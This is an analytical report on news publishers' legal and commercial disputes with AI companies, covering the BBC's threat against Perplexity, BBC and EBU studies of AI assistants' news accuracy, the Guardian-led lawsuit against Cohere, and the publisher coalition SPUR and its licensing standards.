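Other publishers went further than the BBC. CNN, for example, sued Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items. Unlike CNN, the BBC would be spending licence-fee money on a lawsuit, which it might lose.

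Even without a lawsuit, the letter may have helped the BBC by giving ministers a well-publicised example of why it wanted its intellectual property protected. The government was considering whether to let AI companies train on copyright work without asking. A few weeks before the letter, the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, had told a media conference that he needed "IP protection" and that Britain would be "in crisis" if it kept drifting.

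### Why a British court might not have helped

British copyright law applies to copying done in Britain. If Perplexity trained its model on servers in the United States, the BBC would have to challenge that training under American law. AI companies argue that American law allows such training without permission as "fair use".

The photo agency Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, the London developer of an image generator, in the High Court. Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial after accepting that it had no evidence of training in Britain, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It then relied on a rule against dealing in infringing copies, which can cover copies made abroad and imported. The court rejected this claim because it found that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and so was not an infringing copy.

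Getty's appeal was still pending in spring 2026. Unless it succeeds, a developer can apparently train a model abroad on British journalism and offer it to British customers without infringing UK copyright, as long as the model doesn't contain copies of the articles. The BBC could try to show that Perplexity's model had memorised BBC text, but it would need much better evidence than an answer the model generated with the article in its prompt.

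The BBC's claim over the answers themselves looks stronger. If Perplexity answers a user in Britain with three paragraphs of a BBC article, it has delivered a copy to that user. The claim doesn't depend on where Perplexity trained the model, and the Getty ruling on what a model contains doesn't settle it.

The BBC would still have to show that Perplexity took a substantial part of an article, which courts judge by the importance of the words as well as their number. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so Perplexity can report the merger in its own words. British law also allows fair dealing for quotation and for reporting current events, usually on condition that the user credits the source. Perplexity's links to the BBC would help it meet that condition. The BBC's point about competition would count against Perplexity, because courts are less likely to find copying fair if it replaces the original.

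Perplexity might also argue that its users are responsible for the copying. It is already arguing in a New York court that it isn't liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. A claim for breach of the BBC's terms of use would avoid some of these questions, but only if a judge accepted that the terms bind a crawler's operator.

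Parliament could at least have settled whether AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work. The government first proposed a copyright exception that would let AI companies train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Publishers wanted AI companies to have to ask first. In a March 2026 report, the government dropped its proposal and said it "no longer has a preferred option".

This was only a partial victory for the BBC. The exception would have made it legal in Britain to train on a lot of journalism without paying. But an opt-out system might have given legal force to signals such as robots.txt, which the BBC already used. Without a new law, the BBC keeps its existing rights but still has to find out where a company trained its model and sue it there.

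The European Union's Court of Justice may rule on AI answers before British courts do. On 10 March 2026 it held a hearing in Like Company v Google, its first case about generative AI and copyright. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about what Google's chatbot showed users. A ruling for the publisher would not bind British judges, but they could take it into account.

### The BBC's first test

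The BBC also accused Perplexity of getting its news wrong, citing research it had published in February 2025. Over a month, its researchers put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC articles as sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then judged the answers on criteria including accuracy, impartiality and how they represented the BBC's work. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* and Nieman Lab both describe the method.

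The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and factual errors in 19%. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the article. Perplexity gave the wrong date for the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley and misquoted a statement from the family of the singer Liam Payne. Gemini said that the National Health Service advises smokers not to use vaping to quit, but the NHS recommends it.

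Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that he had expected some inaccuracy but perhaps not this much.

Reporters quoted a much lower figure than 51% against Perplexity. PYMNTS put it at 17% of Perplexity's responses that used BBC sources, while heise online gave 23%. The journalists scored each answer on several criteria, and the two outlets probably took their figures from different ones. If all 100 of Perplexity's answers used BBC articles, 17% is 17 answers, and with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 26%. heise online also pointed out that Perplexity had done better than most of the other assistants. This makes accuracy a poor explanation of why the BBC singled out Perplexity, though it is consistent with the BBC's threat, which was over alleged scraping.

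The test also can't support the allegation of unauthorised copying, because the BBC had changed its robots.txt file to let all four assistants read its articles. Most people don't ask a chatbot to use the BBC as a source, so the test is weak evidence of how often the BBC's name appears beside an error in ordinary use.

### The larger test with other broadcasters

The BBC then led a much larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants, in 14 languages. All the broadcasters used the same 30 main questions, and some added questions about local news.

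| | BBC, February 2025 | EBU and BBC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | BBC journalists | Journalists from 22 public broadcasters |
| Any significant issue | 51% of answers | 45% of answers |
| Accuracy | Factual errors in 19% | Major accuracy issues in 20% |
| Sources and quotations | 13% of BBC quotations altered or missing from the article | Serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers |

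Gemini did the worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If the journalists judged equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35%. Most of the gap came from sourcing. In the full report, the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and less than 25% of each other assistant's.

The 45% figure counts answers with at least one significant issue, and not all of them were false. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the EBU published with the study, defines a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. A correct answer could be counted because it gave no source for an important claim or presented somebody's opinion as a fact. The 20% with major accuracy issues is a better guide to how often the assistants got the news badly wrong.

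Some examples show how an AI answer can damage a broadcaster that has made no mistake. Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on the broadcaster's website and wrongly said the broadcaster had reported that he had not. In another test, Copilot gave an outdated number of NATO members and cited a 2023 article from Canada's CBC. The number matched the article, but Sweden had since joined.

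The judges in both studies worked for organisations that had a stake in the results. The EBU used the findings to press regulators to act, and the BBC used the earlier study's findings in a legal threat. Many of the published errors, such as wrong dates, are easy to check, but deciding whether a missing detail makes an answer seriously misleading takes judgement. A test would be more convincing if outside experts marked the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, or if it compared the answers with newspapers' rewrites of BBC stories, which also contain mistakes.

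The EBU reported some improvement since the BBC's first test. The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of this by itself, because the second study used different questions, languages and judges. Both studies are also old. Journalists ran the second one's tests in mid-2025, and AI companies have since replaced the underlying models, so error rates are probably lower today.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research, but neither it nor the BBC had announced a repeat by early December 2026. The fact-checking charity Full Fact has its own benchmark for chatbots. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a series of Full Fact reports on the benchmark, refers to chatbots' "confidence problem" in its subtitle.

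### The false headline on iPhones

The BBC had already won a dispute about accuracy with Apple, a much bigger company than Perplexity. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that used AI to summarise groups of notifications produced a headline from BBC News alerts that falsely claimed Luigi Mangione had shot himself, and the claim appeared to be the BBC's own reporting. Mangione was accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

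After the BBC complained, Apple suspended the summaries in January 2025. Apple brought them back for news apps later that year, with a warning that a summary could change the meaning of a headline.

This dispute was about accuracy rather than scraping or payment. The BBC had sent the alerts to people who had installed its app, and Apple's software had rewritten them before they appeared on screen. Anyone who saw the false headline would reasonably have blamed the BBC, and a licence fee from Apple would not have corrected it.

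Apple could switch off the summaries with little harm to its business, because it sells phones and people would still get the original alerts. Perplexity's whole business is writing answers from other people's pages, so giving the BBC what it wanted would do Perplexity far more harm.

### Why payment would not be enough

*AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) describes two harms to publishers, lost traffic and lost trust. An AI company can compensate a newspaper for lost traffic by paying it. Lost trust matters more to the BBC, which told Perplexity that inaccurate answers were "injuring the BBC's reputation with audiences", including the households that pay the licence fee. If those households come to see the BBC as unreliable, money from an AI company won't persuade them to keep paying the fee.

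The EBU and the BBC noted that many people trust AI assistants to be accurate, and publishers' names may be part of the reason. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, cited a survey suggesting that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, citing the BBC for something it never reported makes the error more believable.

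Copyright law gives the BBC little help against inaccurate answers. Its claim is strongest when Perplexity repeats an article word for word, and such an answer is usually accurate. If Perplexity makes up a quotation and attributes it to the BBC, it damages the BBC's reputation but hasn't copied anything. The BBC would have to use another area of law, such as defamation, or get Perplexity to agree to accuracy rules in a contract.

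An ordinary licence could make the problem worse. If Perplexity paid the BBC and used more of its articles at the same error rate, more false answers would carry the BBC's name, and readers might assume the BBC had approved them. The BBC would need terms that the FT and the Guardian have not announced in their deals, such as a deadline for correcting errors, regular independent tests, and the right to withdraw its articles if too many answers failed the tests.

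Keeping its articles away from AI companies doesn't protect the BBC's reputation either. IPPR warned that the BBC's block on ChatGPT increases the risk of misrepresentation, because ChatGPT then relies on secondary sources. If Perplexity had done everything the BBC asked, it might also have ended up describing BBC stories from secondary sources.

Archer said in October 2025 that the BBC wanted AI assistants to succeed and was "open to working with AI companies". The BBC and the EBU wrote the toolkit they published that month partly for those companies. Under its voluntary guidelines, AI companies should get facts and quotations right, give the necessary context, separate fact from opinion, and provide sources that readers can check.

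## The Guardian's lawsuit against Cohere

On 13 February 2025, four months before the BBC threatened Perplexity, the Guardian and 13 other publishers sued Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses, in a federal court in New York. The other plaintiffs included Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes and the Toronto Star, as well as Politico and Business Insider, both owned by Axel Springer, which now also owns the Telegraph. All 14 belong to the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body that had never before organised a lawsuit against an AI company, according to Axios' *News publishers sue Cohere for copyright and trademark infringement* (2025).

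In Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), which opened the case, the publishers wrote that Cohere trains and hosts all its models in the United States. If that is right, suing in New York rather than London lets the Guardian avoid the problem that undid Getty's training claim in Britain, which was where the training took place. Cohere may dispute this, since it later listed "extraterritoriality" among its defences.

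### What the publishers allege

The publishers attached a list of more than 4,000 articles that they say Cohere copied. They allege that Cohere used their articles to train Command, its main family of models, partly through C4, a public dataset filtered from Common Crawl's copies of the web. The Guardian's website was the sixth-largest source in one version of C4. If Cohere trained on C4, it almost certainly trained on Guardian articles, and the main dispute is whether it needed permission.

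Command can also search the web and write answers from what it finds. To do this, Cohere's system first has to copy each article in full, and the publishers count every copy as an infringement, whatever the answer contains. On a Cohere website for technical users, a panel called "Under the Hood" let people read the copies, even when the originals were behind a paywall.

Some of Command's answers repeated articles word for word. Business Insider published a story about Disney at 11:08 one morning in October 2024, and by 1:14 that afternoon Command was reproducing almost all of it, including the notice that only subscribers could read it. The publishers' investigators had asked for that story by its headline, but they got a nearly complete Miami Herald article just by asking about budget strains on future transit funding in Miami-Dade County.

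The publishers also object to summaries that take the place of an article. In one of their examples, an investigator asked Command what the Toronto Star had said about Ticketmaster stopping ticket transfers for Taylor Swift's tour. Command produced several paragraphs that followed the Star's article closely. They opened with the same news and the same fan whose tickets had been stolen, then covered other fans' complaints and Ticketmaster's response, and ended with the fan's view that the company should have acted sooner. The publishers marked the phrases Command had copied or lightly reworded, and argued that nobody who read this would need the original.

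Since copyright doesn't protect facts, anyone may report that the fan lost her tickets. The Star's claim therefore depends on its wording and the order in which it told the story. Much of the matching text is very plain, such as the statement that the fan had tickets for one of the Toronto shows. Command also left out the article's most distinctive line, a joke based on a Swift song title. This makes the example much weaker than the Business Insider one.

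Last, the publishers allege that Command generated fake articles under their names. The Guardian had published a report about survivors returning to the site of the massacre at Israel's Nova music festival. When an investigator asked Command for this report with web search turned off, it produced an article about a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada, credited it to the Guardian reporter Luke Harding, and quoted a man murdered in that shooting. The publishers say this infringes their trademarks because readers will think the Guardian wrote the article.

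### How much money is at stake

The publishers want the court to stop Cohere from training on their articles, make it destroy its copies, and award damages of up to $150,000 per article. American law sets a range for these statutory damages, and a court awards them once per work, however many times the defendant copied it. The table applies several rates to 4,000 articles. The last column divides each total equally among the 14 publishers, so it is only a rough guide, because they own different numbers of the articles. The $3,000 rate is roughly what Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay per book to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

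| Rate per article | Total | One publisher's equal share |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual legal minimum | $3m | $0.2m |
| $3,000, as in Anthropic's settlement | $12m | $0.9m |
| $30,000, the usual maximum | $120m | $8.6m |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $600m | $43m |

Cohere could not easily pay the higher sums. Its annualised revenue had only recently passed $100 million when it responded to the lawsuit in May 2025, according to BetaKit's *Outcome of copyright case against Cohere uncertain but likely “precedent-setting”*. The publishers also may not qualify for statutory damages on every article, because a copyright owner generally must have registered the work before the copying began or soon after publication.

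### Cohere's defence

Cohere called the lawsuit "misguided and frivolous" on the day it was filed. It said it would have welcomed a conversation with the publishers first, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The publishers say Cohere had already received a letter telling it to stop.

In May 2025 Cohere accused the publishers of using its software to "manufacture a case". According to The Canadian Press' *Cohere asks U.S. court to toss complaint from media alleging copyright infringement*, it argued that they must have "stylized" their prompts to draw out their own articles, and that they had used a demonstration site for developers rather than a Cohere product. It added that they had not identified any real customer who had used Command this way. Cohere's customers search their own companies' data, translate documents and check compliance with internal rules, according to the summary of its motion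 in MLex's *Cohere moves to dismiss news publishers' US infringement claims* (2025).

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Command is taking the Guardian's readers, since an employee searching a company's contracts would not otherwise have been reading the Guardian, but a poor one to the claim about training, because Cohere would have made those copies before any customer used Command. Cohere itself had also advertised Command as a way to keep up with "the latest news". The first example it published of its chatbot at work was an answer based on an article from Wired, a Condé Nast magazine.

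Cohere later filed 17 defences, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cohere files answer to Advance Local Media’s Complaint* (2025) reproduces. The most important is fair use, which American judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

### The first ruling

Cohere asked the court to dismiss only the claims about summaries and trademarks, and the publishers' fallback claim that Cohere is liable for copying by its users. It left the claims about training, grounding and word-for-word copies for later.

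On 13 November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon denied all of Cohere's motion to dismiss some of the publishers' claims. At this stage she had to assume that the facts they alleged were true and decide only whether the claims were plausible (McMahon, 2025, *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*).

Cohere argued that Command's summaries restate facts in new sentences. McMahon replied that some of the publishers' examples were nearly identical to the originals, and mentioned a New Yorker article from which Command had allegedly copied eight of ten paragraphs with very minor changes. The investigator had asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", a phrase few people would think of by themselves, so this example also gives some support to Cohere's complaint about stylised prompts.

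McMahon refused to set a percentage below which copying is safe. She relied on a 1999 appeal ruling in which the judges said that a court cannot settle infringement by counting words. Nikkei, which now owns the FT, had brought that case against a company selling English abstracts of its Japanese news articles.

The ruling is less useful to publishers than it looks, because McMahon was discussing summaries that included copied passages. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) suggests that Cohere may have meant real paraphrases. An answer that reports the Guardian's facts in new words and a new order could still be lawful, and many AI answers do this.

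McMahon also accepted, for now, examples that came only from the publishers' investigators, because outsiders can't see what Cohere's customers do. The publishers may later need more than this. According to the same blog, the judge in Getty's British case gave such evidence less weight than evidence of ordinary use.

Cohere said it used the publishers' names on the invented articles only to identify what the user had asked for. McMahon doubted that this defence applied. She agreed with the publishers that by the same logic a company could put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel hadn't made.

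She did not decide whether Cohere had copied any particular article unlawfully, or whether training or grounding is fair use.

### The case in late 2026

No ruling on fair use in the Cohere case had been announced by early December 2026. The latest published schedule, from April, gives both sides until 18 December to file for summary judgment, a decision by Judge McMahon on all or part of the case without a trial (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, 2026). She would then need time to read the arguments, so a decision before 2027 is very unlikely.

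In the meantime, the two sides have been exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their newsroom AI policies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. Cohere may want to argue that the publishers benefit from the kind of training they object to. The Guardian, for example, agreed to roll out ChatGPT Enterprise as part of its OpenAI deal.

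Another New York judge may rule on fair use first. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for summary judgment in the lawsuits brought by the New York Times and other publishers. On 23 October 2026 the publishers replied in a 76-page brief that neither training nor grounding is fair use and that they had never given an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). That judge's ruling would not bind McMahon, but she would surely read it, as she had already cited an earlier ruling from the New York Times case several times.

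Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* thought news publishers would have to show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI training dilutes the market for human journalism. Use of their prose would be easier to show against Cohere than market dilution, given the word-for-word examples and Cohere's business customers.

### Suing one developer and signing with another

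The Guardian announced its OpenAI deal the day after it sued Cohere. Licences take longer than a day to negotiate, so its managers must have prepared the lawsuit and the announcement at the same time. A copyright owner can legally let one company use its work and refuse another. Seven of the 14 plaintiffs, including the Guardian, already had AI licences and told the court so.

The Guardian's chief executive, Anna Bateson, said in 2024 that she was ready to "do a deal" with AI companies. According to its published approach to AI, quoted by Press Gazette, the newspaper chooses AI tools based on how far their developers have considered "permissioning, transparency and fair reward".

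In practice the Guardian has not followed that line strictly. OpenAI had probably trained on the Guardian's articles for years before paying for any. Anthropic had signed no news licences by August 2026, yet the Guardian is not known to have sued it. Money and convenience probably mattered too, since OpenAI was offering a contract, while Cohere was a smaller opponent that the Guardian could sue alongside 13 other plaintiffs. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper that is also suing Cohere, did sue OpenAI and Microsoft, in September 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*).

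### Whether licences help the lawsuit

The publishers cited AI licences, their own and other companies', as evidence that there is a market for their articles and that Cohere is damaging it by not paying. This could weaken Cohere's fair use defence. In 1994 the appeal court that covers New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied articles from scientific journals. One reason was that Texaco could have bought a licence through the Copyright Clearance Center. The same organisation now sells licences for using news articles in companies' internal AI systems, as the publishers pointed out in their complaint.

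One objection to this argument is that it is circular, because a publisher loses a licence fee only if the law entitles it to one, and the court has yet to decide that. Two federal judges in California accepted versions of this objection in June 2025, in authors' lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta over training on their books. Those rulings don't bind McMahon, and neither case was about grounding. The publishers' argument is stronger for grounding, because an answer written from an article published that morning can directly replace the article.

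The publishers' licences with other AI companies helped their case. McMahon wrote that readers are especially likely to believe an invented article is real because the publishers have publicly announced those licences. A reader who knows that ChatGPT has a deal with the Guardian might reasonably assume that Command has one too.

Licences are less helpful for increasing the damages. If the publishers asked for their actual losses, Cohere's lawyers would want to see what OpenAI pays. Suppose the Guardian gets $5 million a year for access to a million articles. That is $5 an article, while the minimum for statutory damages is $750, so the Guardian would do far better with statutory damages.

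### Whether the lawsuit raises the price of a licence

Some of the plaintiffs wanted the case to shape how journalism is licensed, as well as punish Cohere. Pam Wasserstein, the president of Vox Media, said they hoped to "establish the terms of the playing field for licensed use of journalism", according to Engadget's *Major publishers sue AI startup Cohere over copyright infringement*.

An AI company will compare the price of a licence with the cost of going without one. Suppose a developer expects to spend $10 million on lawyers and thinks it has a 20% chance of having to pay $120 million in damages. Going without a licence would then cost it $34 million on average. If a court ruling raises the chance of losing to 50%, the average cost rises to $70 million, and the developer should be willing to pay much more for a licence. But if the courts decide that training is fair use, the developer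 has little reason to pay for permission to train.

The lawsuit could therefore lower the price of the Guardian's next licence as well as raise it, because a loss would give OpenAI a good argument for paying less when its contract with the Guardian ends. The FT and the Telegraph have spent nothing on the case, but a win would help them about as much as the Guardian.

No published price shows that suing has made a licence more expensive. The Guardian and OpenAI agreed terms before any judge had considered the claims against Cohere. Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in a contract, but the contract price is secret. Google reportedly puts no-sue clauses in its contracts, which is better evidence that AI companies will pay something to avoid lawsuits.

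### The Microsoft poll

An earlier dispute concerned an AI-generated poll rather than payment. In October 2023 Microsoft's news service republished, under licence, a Guardian report about Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach whose body had been found at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software placed a poll beside the report inviting readers to guess whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. Angry readers blamed the newspaper, and one called for a reporter named on the article to be sacked.

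Bateson wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the poll had caused the Guardian "significant reputational damage" and could distress James's family. She asked him to promise that Microsoft would get the newspaper's approval before using experimental AI beside Guardian journalism, and would tell readers when it used AI there. Microsoft took the poll down, switched off AI-generated polls on all news articles and said it was investigating.

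Microsoft could drop the polls with little loss, as Apple later did with its notification summaries. But this time the Guardian had already licensed its work to the company that harmed it. A trademark claim like the one against Cohere would have been difficult because Microsoft had not presented the poll as the Guardian's work. The Guardian needed a contract that let it veto such features.

Bateson similarly argued in her letter that strong copyright law lets publishers negotiate how other companies use their journalism. When the Guardian announced its licence with OpenAI sixteen months later, it did not mention a right to approve new AI features.

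## Why they moved from separate deals to common standards

In June 2025 Jon Slade, the FT's chief executive, told a media conference that a "kind of NATO for news" would help the industry. Anna Bateson of the Guardian and Anna Jones of the Telegraph were on the same panel. According to Tobitt, Slade said publishers were all spending more each year to keep AI companies away from their articles, so he saw "a good argument for a lot more collaboration".

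Eight months later, on 26 February 2026, Slade, Bateson and Jones joined Tim Davie of the BBC and David Rhodes of Sky News in signing the open letter that launched SPUR. By then the Guardian and the FT had each signed with Google, and the BBC's threat against Perplexity had produced no public result.

SPUR's members have not promised to act together when an AI company scrapes one of them. If a company scrapes the Telegraph, the FT can go on selling articles to that company.

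### What the founders said and what others inferred

InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* reproduces the whole letter. The five wrote that AI developers had scraped and reused their journalism with "no common standards to enable permission or payment", and that this was weakening the business that pays for reporting. They also wrote that people can't see how AI companies' products create their answers, and that this could erode trust in the news. The second complaint matters most to the BBC, which had spent a year testing AI products' answers.

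The letter does not mention the other explanations that people have given for SPUR:

| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Scraping without permission or payment | All five founders, in the letter |
| Loss of public trust | All five founders, in the letter |
| The rising cost of blocking | Slade, in June 2025 |
| Many publishers facing a few AI companies | David Buttle of SPUR, speaking for himself |
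| No reliable usage data | Buttle and SPUR, mostly after the launch |
| Technology companies designing marketplaces | Tobitt, reporting SPUR's aims |

CJR also explained the move by saying that resistance to uncompensated use of journalism by AI companies "overrides most existing differences" between rivals. This is probably true, but publishers had objected to such use since at least 2023, so it doesn't explain why these five waited until 2026. It also doesn't explain why they chose to write standards instead of suing together.

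### Many sellers and few buyers

Buttle is right that a fragmented industry faces a handful of rich companies, and his point is convincing as an argument about influencing standards, which was his subject. OpenAI has little reason to build a reporting system for one newspaper, but a single format that dozens of publishers accept would cost it about the same to build and be far more useful. SPUR does little about the imbalance in price negotiations, where the FT still faces OpenAI alone.

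In Britain, OpenAI has signed the FT, the Guardian and the magazine publisher Future, as well as News Corp, an American company whose contract also covers the Wall Street Journal. Madhav Chinnappa suggested to the Reuters Institute that OpenAI buys from only one publisher in each country, and Ponsford wrote that it "typically" does. If it had done so in Britain, publishers would have had an even stronger reason to band together.

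OpenAI had signed around 20 publisher deals by October 2026, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). About a fifth of them therefore include British titles. The claim better fits France, Germany and Spain, where OpenAI signed Le Monde, Axel Springer and Prisa. OpenAI may simply want more sources in English, the language in which it has the most users.

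British publishers still had reason to worry about being left out. When SPUR launched, the BBC, Sky News and the Telegraph had no known contract with OpenAI. But the FT and the Guardian did, so fear of being left out can't explain why those two joined.

### The cost of blocking

Slade gave no figure for what the FT spends on blocking, and none of the other founders has published one. SPUR has done work that could reduce the cost. By August 2026 it had completed its first exercises testing publishers' defences against scrapers, according to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*. It planned to send members a report on the results, and Buttle told Digiday that a public version would follow.

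A shared report could save a small publisher from buying a product that doesn't stop scrapers. But each publisher still has to run its own filters, and scrapers will change their methods as publishers get better at blocking them. Blocking costs would fall much further if AI companies stopped scraping, which SPUR can't make them do. So these costs help explain why Slade wanted publishers to collaborate, but not why SPUR's first big project was a reporting standard.

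### The missing usage data

The lack of usage data better explains that choice. Buttle, who was heavily involved in the FT's deal with OpenAI, told the media journalist Ulrike Langer in July 2026 that early agreements of this kind were not built around usage data. The FT's announcement is consistent with this, as it did not promise any specific records. The FT had to agree on a price without knowing how often ChatGPT would use its articles, and it will have to guess again at renewal unless OpenAI has since told it.

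A publisher's own server records show that a crawler fetched an article, but not how often the AI company uses it, because the company can store the copy and draw on it for many answers without fetching it again.

Some AI companies now share more data with publishers. Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead (not to be confused with the publisher Axel Springer), told Digiday that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun introducing their own usage reporting. This weakens the argument that publishers have no data on how AI companies use their work. But each company decides what to report, and in June 2026 Google was still leaving out clicks. Publishers also can't easily compare an "impression" on Google with a "citation" in ChatGPT if each company defines its own terms.

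### Microsoft's and Amazon's marketplaces

On 3 February 2026, 23 days before SPUR's launch, Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web*. Publishers offer articles there and set the licence terms, and AI developers choose what to license for grounding. Payment depends on use, and publishers get usage reports, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft launches Publisher Content Marketplace for AI licensing*. Amazon was planning a similar marketplace, Tobitt reported, and SPUR wanted to influence how both would charge.

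Microsoft said that publishers had helped it decide on licensing, pricing and governance for its marketplace. MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* lists Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, the Associated Press and Vox Media among them. All four are American, and none was among the five publishers that launched SPUR. The account of the publishers' influence also comes from Microsoft, so it may be overstated.

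Slade had called for a coalition eight months before Microsoft's marketplace, but the marketplace may have made the five publishers hurry. Once a marketplace has hundreds of sellers and has settled what counts as a paid use, a British newspaper that joins late will struggle to change the definition. Microsoft also has a conflict of interest, because it runs the marketplace and buys from it for Copilot. The New York Times joined SPUR in October and gave a similar reason. Its executive Rebecca Grossman-Cohen said she wanted standards "not unilaterally set by tech platforms".

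The Associated Press joined SPUR's board in July after helping to design Microsoft's marketplace. It evidently saw the two as compatible.

### What SPUR can decide

SPUR writes standards and recommends them to its members, who don't have to use them. SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions* describes it as a non-profit project initially funded by its founders, and says members keep "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". SPUR sells no licences and collects no royalties. It can take a view on how AI companies should pay, such as per crawl or per answer, but not on how much.

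Founding members of SPUR pay the most and sit on its board, while standard members pay less, according to *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026). Associate members pay a nominal fee, either because they are small or because they want to show support without a full commitment, and trade bodies can join as affiliates. In August SPUR was still finalising its own legal framework, so for at least its first six months it was a joint project of its members rather than a separate legal entity.

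SPUR's membership has grown quickly. The Belgian group Mediahuis joined in the spring as the sixth founding member, and 30 more members followed in June, including CBC/Radio-Canada, Bonnier News and the French group CMA Media. On 12 October SPUR announced more than 40 others, including the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist. The Straits Times then put the total at more than 80 members in over 20 countries, while *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) put it at 76. The Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, was on the board by 18 November (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*). Press Gazette, which has covered SPUR closely, is an associate member.

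These numbers are good evidence that publishers want common standards. They are weaker evidence that publishers are willing to give anything up, because membership costs money but doesn't restrict which deals a publisher can sign.

### Whether competition law explains the lack of prices

Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, gave a commercial reason for SPUR not setting prices. At an industry congress in Marseille in June 2026, he said SPUR was not arguing for collective licensing, "which frankly will minimise the outcome". He presumably reasoned that a body selling everyone's articles together would have to accept an average price, and that the Guardian could do better. No founder is known to have said that competition law was the reason.

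Competition law is probably another reason for the move to common standards. The Competition Act 1998 bans agreements between British businesses that restrict competition, and companies that fix prices together risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The FT's maximum fine would be at least £56 million. Regulators are more lenient about technical standards, provided that anyone can take part and nobody has to adopt the result. SPUR's rules closely fit that description, and the five companies' lawyers almost certainly knew this.

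But the law does allow some collective licensing. NLA Media Access, a company owned by British newspapers, has long sold licences to copy articles from many titles at once. The five could probably have found a lawful way to license AI companies jointly if they had wanted to, so McCabe's commercial reason is likely to be real.

Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* described SPUR's logic as dozens of publishers "moving in lockstep on blocks, telemetry and licensing standards". A joint refusal to deal would be legally riskier than shared standards. Agreeing on a reporting format is ordinary standard-setting, but if the same publishers agreed to block OpenAI until it paid them, a regulator could treat this as an illegal boycott. SPUR can therefore give members technical advice on blocking crawlers more safely than it can tell them which companies to block.

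### Paying by crawl or by answer

When SPUR launched, it planned to consider whether AI companies should pay each time they crawl an article or each time they use it in an answer. Suppose the FT charges 1p either way for its story about the two banks merging:

| What the AI company does | Crawls | Uses in answers | Payment by crawl | Payment by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the story once, stores it and uses it in 1,000 answers | 1 | 1,000 | 1p | £10 |
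| Fetches the story again for each of 1,000 answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | £10 | £10 |
| Fetches 1,000 FT articles and uses ten of them once each | 1,000 | 10 | £10 | 10p |

Publishers earn the same from payment per crawl and payment per use only if the AI company fetches the article afresh for every answer. A company that pays per crawl can cut its bill by storing copies, and Buttle said in Marseille that AI companies increasingly do this. He wanted usage to be the "fundamental unit of value", like the impression (one showing of an advertisement to one person) in digital advertising.

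The FT could instead charge £10 a crawl. But nobody knows at the time of the crawl whether the story will appear in two answers or 1,000, and the AI company would refuse to pay £10 for most articles. The contract could also limit how long the company may store a copy. If the company had to fetch the story again every hour, the FT would earn more from stories that stayed useful for longer, though its payment still wouldn't depend on the number of readers.

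Buttle's main argument for payment by answer is that it follows the publisher's losses. If one in 20 people who read those 1,000 answers would otherwise have opened the FT's article, the FT has lost 50 visits, whether the AI company crawled the page once or 1,000 times.

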